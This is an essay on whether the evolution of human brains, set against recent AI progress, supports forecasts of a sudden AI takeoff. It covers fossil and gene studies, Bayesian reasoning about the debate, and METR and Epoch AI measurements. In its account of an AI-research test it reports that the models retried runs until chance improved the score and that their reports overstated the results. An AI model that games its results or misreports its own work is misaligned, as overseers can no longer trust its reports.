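Researchers disagree about whether hominin brains grew steadily. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and estimates of their age and body mass. Because these estimates and the hominin family tree are uncertain, they repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible trees. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within individual species over time. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not help predict its brain size, which counts against the idea that brains grew in short bursts when new species formed.

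Brain size also seems to have increased faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals, as a feedback loop between brains and culture would produce. But a model with a single accelerating trend fitted the data less well than one that gave each species its own rate.

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) groups skulls into 100,000-year periods and finds that brains grew in two bursts, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change before or between. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes an 80% jump in brain size when *Homo erectus* appeared, while lakes in East Africa were repeatedly filling and drying up.

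Part of the disagreement is about how to classify fossils. Tattersall and colleagues, who also think brains grew irregularly, believe that researchers assign fossils to too few species. If one of the species in Püschel and colleagues' data was really several, the apparent growth within it might have come from a larger-brained species replacing a smaller-brained one. Püschel and colleagues tried alternative classifications, but these can't include species that nobody has recognised.

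Even during the bursts, average brain size changed little within a lifetime. If it grew from 600 to 900 millilitres between 2 and 1.5 million years ago, it increased by a mean of 0.015 millilitres per generation. The actual growth may have been much less steady. A very helpful mutation can spread through a whole population in a few tens of thousands of years, so we could easily miss a sudden increase caused by a single gene when we group skulls into periods of 100,000 years.

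In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) compared brain and body size in 1,504 mammal species. They found that as mammals get larger, a given percentage increase in body mass comes with a smaller percentage increase in brain mass. After allowing for this, they found that relative brain size changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. But it also changed about 21 times faster than that rate on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, and 16 times faster on the elephants' branch, so rapid change in brain size does not always lead to exceptional intelligence.

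Primates had been evolving larger brains relative to their body size for more than 55 million years, a stronger trend than in any other group of mammals. Hominins continued that trend unusually quickly. This fits the view that their brains gained more of the same tissue, though it doesn't rule out other changes.

### Whether natural selection favoured larger brains

Larger brains might have spread because they were useful, or as a side effect of selection for something else. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) explored the second possibility with a mathematical model. Simulated females divide their energy between growing their brains, bodies and ovarian follicles, which determine how many young they can have. Larger brains let them learn skills that bring in more energy. In the simulation of our species, average adult brain mass rose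 from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

This model assumes that only the number of follicles directly affects reproduction, so natural selection doesn't act directly on brain size. Brains grew in the model because genes that enlarged them also led to more follicles later in life. Larger brains were still useful, because they helped females get the energy to reproduce. González-Forero says the model shows how human brain size could have evolved but doesn't establish that it did evolve that way.

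The model's implications for learning may matter more for AI. Simulated brains reached the size of Neanderthal or modern human brains only when females kept gaining much from further learning. When the returns to learning fell sharply, brains grew no larger than those of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky had also inferred from brain growth that returns did not fall sharply. González-Forero suggests that culture could have kept returns up, because skilled people can keep learning from what others know. If so, the growth of human brains is better evidence of the returns to learning in a society full of knowledge than of the returns to a better brain on its own.

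### Genes that increase the number of neurons

A much larger brain doesn't necessarily require many new genetic instructions, because a mutation can enlarge the brain by making progenitors, the cells that produce neurons, divide more times. One extra round of division doubles the number of progenitors and could therefore double the number of neurons. The human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so one or two extra rounds could account for the difference.

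Several genes found only in humans affect progenitors. They arose when errors in copying DNA produced partial duplicates of older genes. One of them, *ARHGAP11B*, appeared about 5 million years ago, and a later mutation of a single DNA letter gave it its present effect. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on organoids, which are clumps of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across, grown from stem cells. Adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids doubled the proportion of basal progenitors, a type important for the growth of the cortex. Blocking its effect in human organoids reduced basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level.

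Those experiments mainly used one line of stem cells from each species and followed the cells for at most about two weeks, so they could not show how many neurons an adult brain would have. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) found that the gene increased the number of neurons in the upper layers of the cortex in ferrets. Fischer and colleagues also describe studies in which the gene made the cortex larger and more folded in marmosets, which are small monkeys, and improved mental abilities in mice. The marmosets were fetuses, so nobody could test whether the gene made them more intelligent.

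Another human gene family, *NOTCH2NL*, keeps progenitors dividing for longer before they become neurons. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that working copies appeared about 2.1 million years ago. Chimpanzees and gorillas have their own partial copies, but these lack the deletion of four DNA letters that allows the human copies to make a stable protein.

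Experiments have given mixed results about which progenitor cells *NOTCH2NL* affects. According to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, one version increased basal progenitors in mouse embryos, while another increased a different type but had no effect on basal ones. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* reports that human organoids without *NOTCH2NL* were smaller and matured too early.

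*Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* links missing copies of *NOTCH2NL* in people to unusually small heads, and extra copies to unusually large ones. But these deletions and duplications usually involve neighbouring genes too. Real and colleagues found that only one version, *NOTCH2NLA*, is present in every human chromosome set they examined, and that the others vary in copy number.

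The effect of one gene may depend on another. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues, 2025) studied two human genes in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids. *NOTCH2NLB* enlarged the pool of early progenitors, and *NBPF14* caused more of their offspring to become basal progenitors. Together, the two genes increased the number of basal progenitors without using up the early ones.

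*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* questions whether genes like these were essential to the growth of the cortex. By its figures, chimpanzees have nearly five times as many cortical neurons as macaques, an increase that genes found only in humans cannot explain. Whatever enlarged ape brains could have continued to enlarge hominin brains. The human genes may still have contributed, but primates clearly had other ways to grow larger brains.

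### Connections and slow development

*SRGAP2C*, which appeared about 2.4 million years ago, blocks an older gene, *SRGAP2A*, that limits the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) and helps them mature. As a result, neurons form more synapses, which take longer to mature (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019, *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*). Human cortical neurons have both traits. In mice, the gene also gave some neurons more connections from other parts of the cortex and improved performance on sensory tasks.

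Mice are distant relatives of humans, so Meng, Lin and colleagues put *SRGAP2C* into macaques (*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, 2023). They scanned the brains of four monkeys with the gene and four without. At three months, the monkeys with the gene had smaller brains, but their brains were still growing at three years, when the others' had already reached their peak size. The monkeys with the gene were also better at planning and carrying out movements.

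However, the monkeys' cortex was no thicker than normal, and the evidence that their synapses matured slowly came from only two animals with *SRGAP2C* and two without. The researchers inserted up to six copies of the gene at random places in the monkeys' DNA, which is not how it arose in hominins. The study suggests that *SRGAP2C* slows brain development in primates, but it provides little evidence about reasoning and none about language.

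Other evidence suggests human brains develop slowly. In 2012, Daniel Miller and colleagues compared myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres, in humans and chimpanzees. Myelin in the chimpanzee cortex reached adult levels at about sexual maturity, but in humans it kept increasing beyond late adolescence. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* describes possible harm from developing too fast. Mutations in *SYNGAP1*, a gene that helps set the pace of synapse development, can make synapses mature early and are a major cause of intellectual disability.

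Slow development may give children more time to learn while their brains are still easy to change. The closest counterpart in AI would be a longer or differently timed training process, which developers can already try without discovering a new algorithm. But nobody knows how much of human ability came from slower development.

### Changes in how cells use genes

Humans and other primates have very similar proteins. *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution* cites this similarity as evidence that the human cortex evolved mainly through changes in how cells use their genes. Many researchers have looked for such changes in human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other animals but changed quickly in hominins.

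Researchers have identified about 3,000 of these regions, 96% of which do not code for proteins, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025). Nearly half may be enhancers. The human version of one enhancer, HARE5, made progenitors divide more and enlarged the cortex in mice. A 2015 commentary on that experiment was titled *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

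Tan and colleagues studied a region of 442 DNA letters called HAR123, nine of which differ between humans and chimpanzees. When they deleted it from human stem cells, the cells had trouble turning into neural progenitors. The chimpanzee version restored most of this ability, although more cells remained at an early stage than with the human version. Mice without the region were worse at adjusting to changes in a task. This shows that the region matters for flexible behaviour in mice, but it doesn't show that the human changes made people more flexible.

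Other differences have turned out to be small. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* reports a test of two enhancers in human organoids. The chimpanzee versions were slightly less active than the human ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. *Lineage-specific regulatory evolution* describes a test of 14,042 DNA variants at once, all specific to modern humans. The affected genes were especially likely to be involved in the development of the cerebellum and vocal tract. These tests measure gene activity in cells, so they can identify candidate changes but not their effects on a brain.

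### Mostly the same cells

*A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* reports that comparisons across species have found no type of neuron in the neocortex that is entirely specific to humans. We might expect to find such neurons if hominins had evolved a new kind of brain tissue. The human neocortex instead differs from that of other species in how active particular genes are, in the proportions of each cell type and in how the cells connect.

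In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared cells from part of the temporal lobe in adult humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two species of monkey. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar mixtures of cell types arranged in similar layers. Gene activity in neurons had changed faster in the human lineage than in the others, but only a few hundred genes had an activity pattern unique to humans.

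A study from June 2026, *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks*, reports many more differences in the prefrontal cortex of infants. Across 15 cell types, it found thousands of cases in which a gene had become more or less active only in humans. It counted changes separately in each cell type and studied a different age and brain region, so its total does not contradict the earlier one. But it used only three human infants, two chimpanzees and two macaques. With so few individuals, some differences between them could look like differences between species.

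Cells from the two species also look alike early in development. *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* compared gene activity in human and chimpanzee cells and found that the largest differences were between progenitors and neurons, not between species.

These results make it less likely that human intelligence depends on a new component. They are much weaker evidence against a new algorithm, because the same components can run different algorithms if they are connected differently or learn by different rules.

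### The prefrontal cortex and language areas

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps people plan and control their behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as more developed in humans than in other primates, but researchers disagree about whether it is larger than expected for a brain of human size. In 2013, Robert Barton and Chris Venditti found that human frontal lobes are about as large as expected from the size of other brain regions. In 2016, Mariana Gabi and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, reported that the prefrontal region contains about 8% of the neurons in the cortex in both humans and other primates.

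Chad Donahue and colleagues disagreed in 2018, arguing that Gabi's team had used a boundary that leaves out much of the prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. Using boundaries based on the structure and function of the tissue, they found that the prefrontal cortex's share of the whole cortex is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques. The difference between humans and chimpanzees was greater in the white matter beneath the prefrontal cortex, where the human share was up to 1.7 times the chimpanzee share.

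Both sides could be partly right. The prefrontal share increases from macaques to chimpanzees to humans, so a somewhat larger share in humans may fit the general trend among primates. Even on Donahue's figures, a 20% larger share of the cortex is modest compared with the tripling of the whole brain. The extra white matter may be more important, since it suggests that human prefrontal areas have more connections with the rest of the brain.

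Connections between language areas differ more clearly. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans to trace the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. In humans, one branch reaches far into a part of the temporal lobe that helps process word meanings, but in chimpanzees this branch is much smaller or missing. Researchers infer the paths of fibres in these scans from the movement of water, so they can miss some connections and identify false ones. Other researchers have since found signs of a related pathway for hearing in macaques, so an older connection probably expanded in hominins.

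Another supposed sign of language is also older than humans. The planum temporale, which overlaps with a language area, is usually larger on the left side of the human brain. In 1998, Patrick Gannon and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 17 of 18 chimpanzees.

The evidence is similarly limited for *FOXP2*, the gene people most often connect with language. People with a damaged copy have severe difficulty speaking, so normal speech requires the gene. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee one in only two amino acids, but Neanderthals had the same two changes, and nobody has shown that they produced language.

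### How few changes made the difference

The evidence that a few genes had large effects is strongest for brain size. A small change in how long progenitors divide can greatly increase the number of neurons, and single human genes have had such effects in several animals and in organoids. The dates also partly fit, since *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL* appeared shortly before or around the time brains began to grow quickly. But the dates are very uncertain, and *ARHGAP11B* arose millions of years before most of the growth. None of these genes appeared near the start of Gingerich's second burst, 700,000 years ago.

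Nobody has shown that any known genetic change, or combination of changes, produced language or general reasoning. The experiments have measured cells, synapses, the size of the cortex and some simple behaviour, mostly in animals that differ from human ancestors in many other ways. Researchers also choose which genes to study partly because they expect large effects, so the best-known genes may make single changes seem more important than they are. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* lists several duplicated genes that may affect synapses but whose human-specific functions are unknown.

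The biological evidence best supports the view that human ancestors evolved a much larger brain of the usual primate kind, with many smaller changes to its connections, gene activity and pace of development. It gives little direct support to a single new algorithm but can't rule one out, because nobody knows how to infer an algorithm from a skull or a list of active genes. Hominins could also have crossed a threshold in ability through many small changes, none decisive by itself.

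The changes might be numerous and still take up very little of the genome. Human accelerated regions average about 260 DNA letters, so all 3,000 together contain roughly 780,000 letters, which is about 0.03% of the genome and would fit in a 200-kilobyte file. But if thousands of those changes each added a little to human intelligence, AI engineers might have to make thousands of separate improvements to match them. The small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is therefore not good evidence that AI is only one or two discoveries away from a similar leap.

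## How much the comparison should change a forecast

Pope argued that the human leap is almost no evidence about AI, because it was almost certain to happen anyway. How much the human-chimpanzee gap should change a forecast of a sudden takeoff likewise depends on how likely the gap was if intelligence normally improves gradually.

### The number in dispute

A forecaster might start with a 25% probability of a sudden takeoff and assume that a gap like ours was certain to appear if AI is going to take off suddenly. The forecaster still has to estimate how likely the gap was if progress is normally gradual. If that probability is 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the forecast rises from 25% to about 53%. If it is 0.7, the ratio is about 1.4 and the forecast rises to only about 32%.

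| Chance of the gap if progress is gradual | Likelihood ratio | Forecast starting from 10% | Starting from 25% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 69% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 27% | 53% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 11% | 27% | 53% |

Two people who agree on all the fossil and genetic evidence and start from the same forecast can still reach very different conclusions if they disagree about the number in the first column. One way to estimate that number is to imagine a hundred planets where intelligence improves gradually and evolution has produced a civilisation, and ask on how many of them the species that built it has vastly outdone its closest living relatives.

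Christiano's explanation of the gap is that natural selection began to reward different abilities. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, he wrote that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the gap. If the explanation had a 30% chance of being true before anyone considered the gap, and would have produced the gap if true, then gradual progress had at least a 30% chance of producing it. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 3.3, so the forecast can't exceed 53%. If culture or luck also had a 20% chance of producing the gap where Christiano's explanation is false, the probability of the gap under gradual progress rises to 44% and the forecast falls to 43%.

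Yudkowsky replied that a theory often deserves a low prior if it has to explain away the few facts we have that seem to contradict it. People can save almost any theory by adding an assumption for each such fact, but each assumption makes the whole explanation less probable. An explanation that needs three independent assumptions, each 60% likely, has a prior of about 22%. He also asked what readers would think of a mirror-image essay that took fast takeoff as the default and showed only that the arguments for slow takeoff might be wrong.

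His warning applies only to the doubtful part of Christiano's explanation, that a change in selection was enough to produce so large a gap. Biologists knew long before this debate that selection favours reproduction rather than invention, and that the traits it favours change with conditions. The biology therefore makes 0.05 look too low, but it does not justify 0.9.

The calculation also applies a claim about intelligence directly to AI takeoff. Intelligence might have thresholds at which small improvements to a brain have enormous effects, yet AI could still take off gradually, for example because developers are short of chips. If a sudden takeoff has a 60% chance with such thresholds and a 10% chance without them, raising the probability of thresholds from 25% to 53% raises the probability of a sudden takeoff only from about 23% to 36%.

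### One lineage, chosen afterwards

Only one lineage has built a technological civilisation, so nobody can check how often a lineage leaves its relatives this far behind. If three unrelated lineages had each done so, and each case had an independent 0.3 chance under gradual progress, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 37 and the forecast would rise from 25% to 93%.

Forecasters also chose the comparison after they knew how it had turned out. They could have compared elephants with hyraxes, their small living relatives, or early land animals with the fish they came from. If there were 20 such comparisons, and each had an independent 10% chance of showing a dramatic leap even though evolution is normally gradual, at least one would show a leap 88% of the time, so finding one would mean very little. But the human case is the only one that ends in human-level intelligence, so the choice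 was not arbitrary and the comparison still counts as evidence, though weaker evidence than if forecasters had chosen it in advance.

Each side can also pick the feature that suits it. People who expect a sudden takeoff stress that the gap opened in about 1% of the time since our ancestors split from those of the octopus. People who expect gradual progress can stress that our species spent most of its 300,000 years without farming. A fair estimate has to use both facts. If the size of the gap favours a sudden takeoff by 3.3 to 1, but the long wait before farming is twice as likely under gradual progress, the combined evidence favours a sudden takeoff by about 1.7 to 1, and the forecast rises from 25% to 36%.

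### Counting the same fact twice

Yudkowsky's story of the two observers, his comparison with Fermi's pile, and Soares's sharp left turn all draw on humans' sudden success. A forecaster who gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 and treats them as independent will multiply them to get 8, raising a 25% forecast to 73%. If all three describe the same fact, the combined ratio is still 2 and the forecast should be 40%. The growth of hominin brains adds some separate information, because researchers measure it from skulls rather than from human achievements.

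The replies also overlap. Changing selection, culture and the extinction of other hominins are three ways gradual progress could have produced the gap, so they all raise the same probability. If their chances of being enough to produce it were independent, at 30%, 30% and 20%, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was enough, and the forecast would be 35%. They are probably not independent, because culture changes which traits selection favors, so the combined chance should be somewhat lower than 61%.

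Arguments about timelines and takeoff speed share premises too. If a small improvement to an ape's brain was enough for human intelligence, engineers who have built an AI as intelligent as an ape may need only a few more discoveries to reach human level. That favours both an early arrival and a sudden takeoff. Someone who comes to believe the premise should revise both forecasts, but because both rest on the same premise, the success of one is not independent confirmation of the reasoning behind the other.

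Other premises move the two forecasts in different directions. If human intelligence depended on a rare innovation, AI may arrive later than expected and then advance suddenly once somebody finds the missing idea. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has large effects sooner, because weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky objected that these effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence, and that the date of superintelligence depends on which view is right. In his view, a slow takeoff starts slightly before a fast one would peak, but peaks later.

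### When observation replaces an analogy

The heights of a newborn girl's parents help predict her adult height. Once she is 25 and someone has measured her, her parents' heights add nothing. Statisticians call this screening off, meaning that one piece of information makes another redundant. At 12, her own height is the better guide, but her parents' heights still help a little because she has more growing to do.

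AI forecasting is at a similar stage. Forecasters no longer need to study apes to learn what happens when a language model is made a thousand times larger, because developers have already done it. When the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November 2026, the biggest influence was a measurement of progress at Anthropic. Evolution can still inform forecasts of what AI will do next, but the AI record can outweigh it. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of a sudden takeoff at 53% and 32% because they disagree about apes. If the AI record is four times as likely under gradual progress as under a sudden takeoff, their forecasts fall to 22% and 11%, and the difference between them nearly halves.

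The AI record can't be very informative about takeoff speed if a sudden takeoff would begin only at a threshold that AI has not reached. Years of steady progress would then be about as likely whether takeoff will be sudden or gradual. It is therefore important to find where the two views made different predictions about the period before any such threshold.

### What each side expected

In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought the record so far supported his own view. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as surprises for people who expected smooth progress. Christiano thought predictions for 2015 to 2020 based on Yudkowsky's views would have been more wrong than right. He said that anyone who wants credit for past surprises has to state in advance what to expect next. They looked for a bet but did not settle on one, largely because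 Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions are about the very end of AI development.

| | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Steadily more useful | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him | Rapid, fairly regular improvement |
| Source of the most powerful AI | The heavily funded mainstream | Quite possibly an unusual prototype outside it | The mainstream, so far |
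| AI research | AI speeds it up gradually, well before the end | Very little time between mediocre and great self-improvement | A marked speedup at one leading company |
| World economy | Very likely a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe | Close to its trend until the end | No such year yet |

The coding and mainstream rows favour Christiano, but only modestly, because Yudkowsky allowed for those outcomes. The economic row favours neither yet. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like Christiano's view coming true.

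Christiano's numbers were less accurate than his general picture. He suggested that annual income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start below $10 million and double every year, which gives at most $320 million after five years. That looks far too low for an industry in which Anthropic has just had a very successful stock market listing, but growth can be faster than expected without being a sudden leap.

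*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that AI slightly worse than the most powerful kind would already transform the world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the institute's overall measure of AI ability. None met the standard the institute sets for its employees. Companies pay for such models anyway, so AI below human level is at least proving valuable, whereas an animal with most of the human brain's machinery makes no comparable use of technology.

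Looking back in 2026, Astral Codex Ten found only two bends in the main trends of AI progress. The size of training runs bent around 2010, and the length of tasks AI could complete bent around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each answer. Yudkowsky was more accurate about dates. He had expected AI well before 2050 because either existing methods would produce results quickly or researchers would find better ones, and so far existing methods have produced results.

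### Longer tasks and uneven abilities

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but about every 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth rate at tenfold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recounts forecasting in January 2026 that the leading model would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

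This is a clear acceleration, but a small discontinuity at most. Two years of tenfold annual growth multiply the horizon by 100, and two years of 3.3-fold growth multiply it by 11, so the faster path ends up less than two years ahead of the slower one. By comparison, each of the ten largest jumps in AI Impacts' history of technology equaled more than a century of earlier progress.

Part of the bend may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could rise quickly through the easier range without AI improving any faster than before. This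 can't explain the rise to 12 hours, since difficulty increases fairly steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single horizon estimate.

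Performance at work is further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models asked to design new AI tests produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

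This unevenness fits Christiano's reading of evolution, in which a search improves whatever it selects for. A computer can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, so developers can automatically reward models for working code and valid proofs, and those abilities have improved fastest. The pattern fits less well with Yudkowsky's account of hominins, who gained many kinds of ability at once. But he thought existing methods had not reached the source of that generality. He also said an AI that did reach it might show no big jump on familiar tasks but improve much faster on tasks few people were measuring.

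### AI that speeds up AI research

The rival views differ most over self-improvement. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). By Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup and reports that METR thinks AI probably caused most of it. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

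In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if algorithms account for the speedup, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out sooner, Cotra arrives at a multiplier of about 10 for each researcher's labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

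In 2021, Yudkowsky expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to appear about a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that is great at it. People went from improving their own ways of thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, an instant on evolution's timescale. If AI has been speeding up Anthropic's research for much of a year, the mediocre stage has already lasted longer than he expected. He could answer that helping human researchers doesn't count, because the AI is not yet improving itself.

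Even given this finding, takeoff could still be very fast. In Christiano's example of continuous progress, one doubling of research speed takes six months and the next takes three. If the intervals keep halving, all the doublings fit into one year. Cotra similarly notes that a naive extrapolation of the speedup gives superintelligence within a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is so much faster than any mainstream view that settling his dispute with Yudkowsky would have few implications for safety work.

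There are too few data points to show whether the speedup was smooth. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued only against a jump that left the rate of progress unchanged.

AI still does much worse when it has to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The models had never seen the published method, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have been copied from older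 techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

Two newer models had probably seen the published method during training. They did better but still fell short of it, so both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out were difficult. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and contrasts the case studies with the many tests in which agents make progress because success is easy to verify.

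These failures are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, where people can supply the ideas and judgement that models lack. They also fit both Christiano's view, in which people will do a shrinking share of the work as models improve, and Yudkowsky's, in which invention could be the missing part that makes everything else take off. Repeating Epoch AI's test on new methods would help decide between the two. A climb from 15% of the human gain to 40% and then 80% over several generations of models would favour Christiano, while a rise from 15% to several times the human gain in one generation would favour Yudkowsky.

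### Where the AI record runs out

Evolution still shows that the failures in Epoch AI's test are not permanent limits on physical systems, though it is no longer needed to show that a machine can write a program. Human brains invent new methods on about 20 watts. People also learn language from far fewer words than models do, so learning can be much more efficient than it is in models.

Evolution's total computation is still a useful upper bound, but only for people who think present methods will stall and developers will then have to search for intelligence much as natural selection did.

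The history of AI provides the least evidence about progress above the human level. Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human player, mostly without large jumps, but no AI yet exceeds people at everything. The biological limits on human brains, such as head size at birth, don't apply to data centres, so evolution gives no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level.

Evolution provides much less evidence about what AI could achieve beyond that level. The difference between chimpanzees and humans is the only known example of a very large difference in general ability between similar brains, and part of it may come from the start of cumulative culture, which cannot happen a second time. Direct observation has not yet made the comparison redundant here, so a forecaster's answer still depends heavily on how surprising they find that difference.
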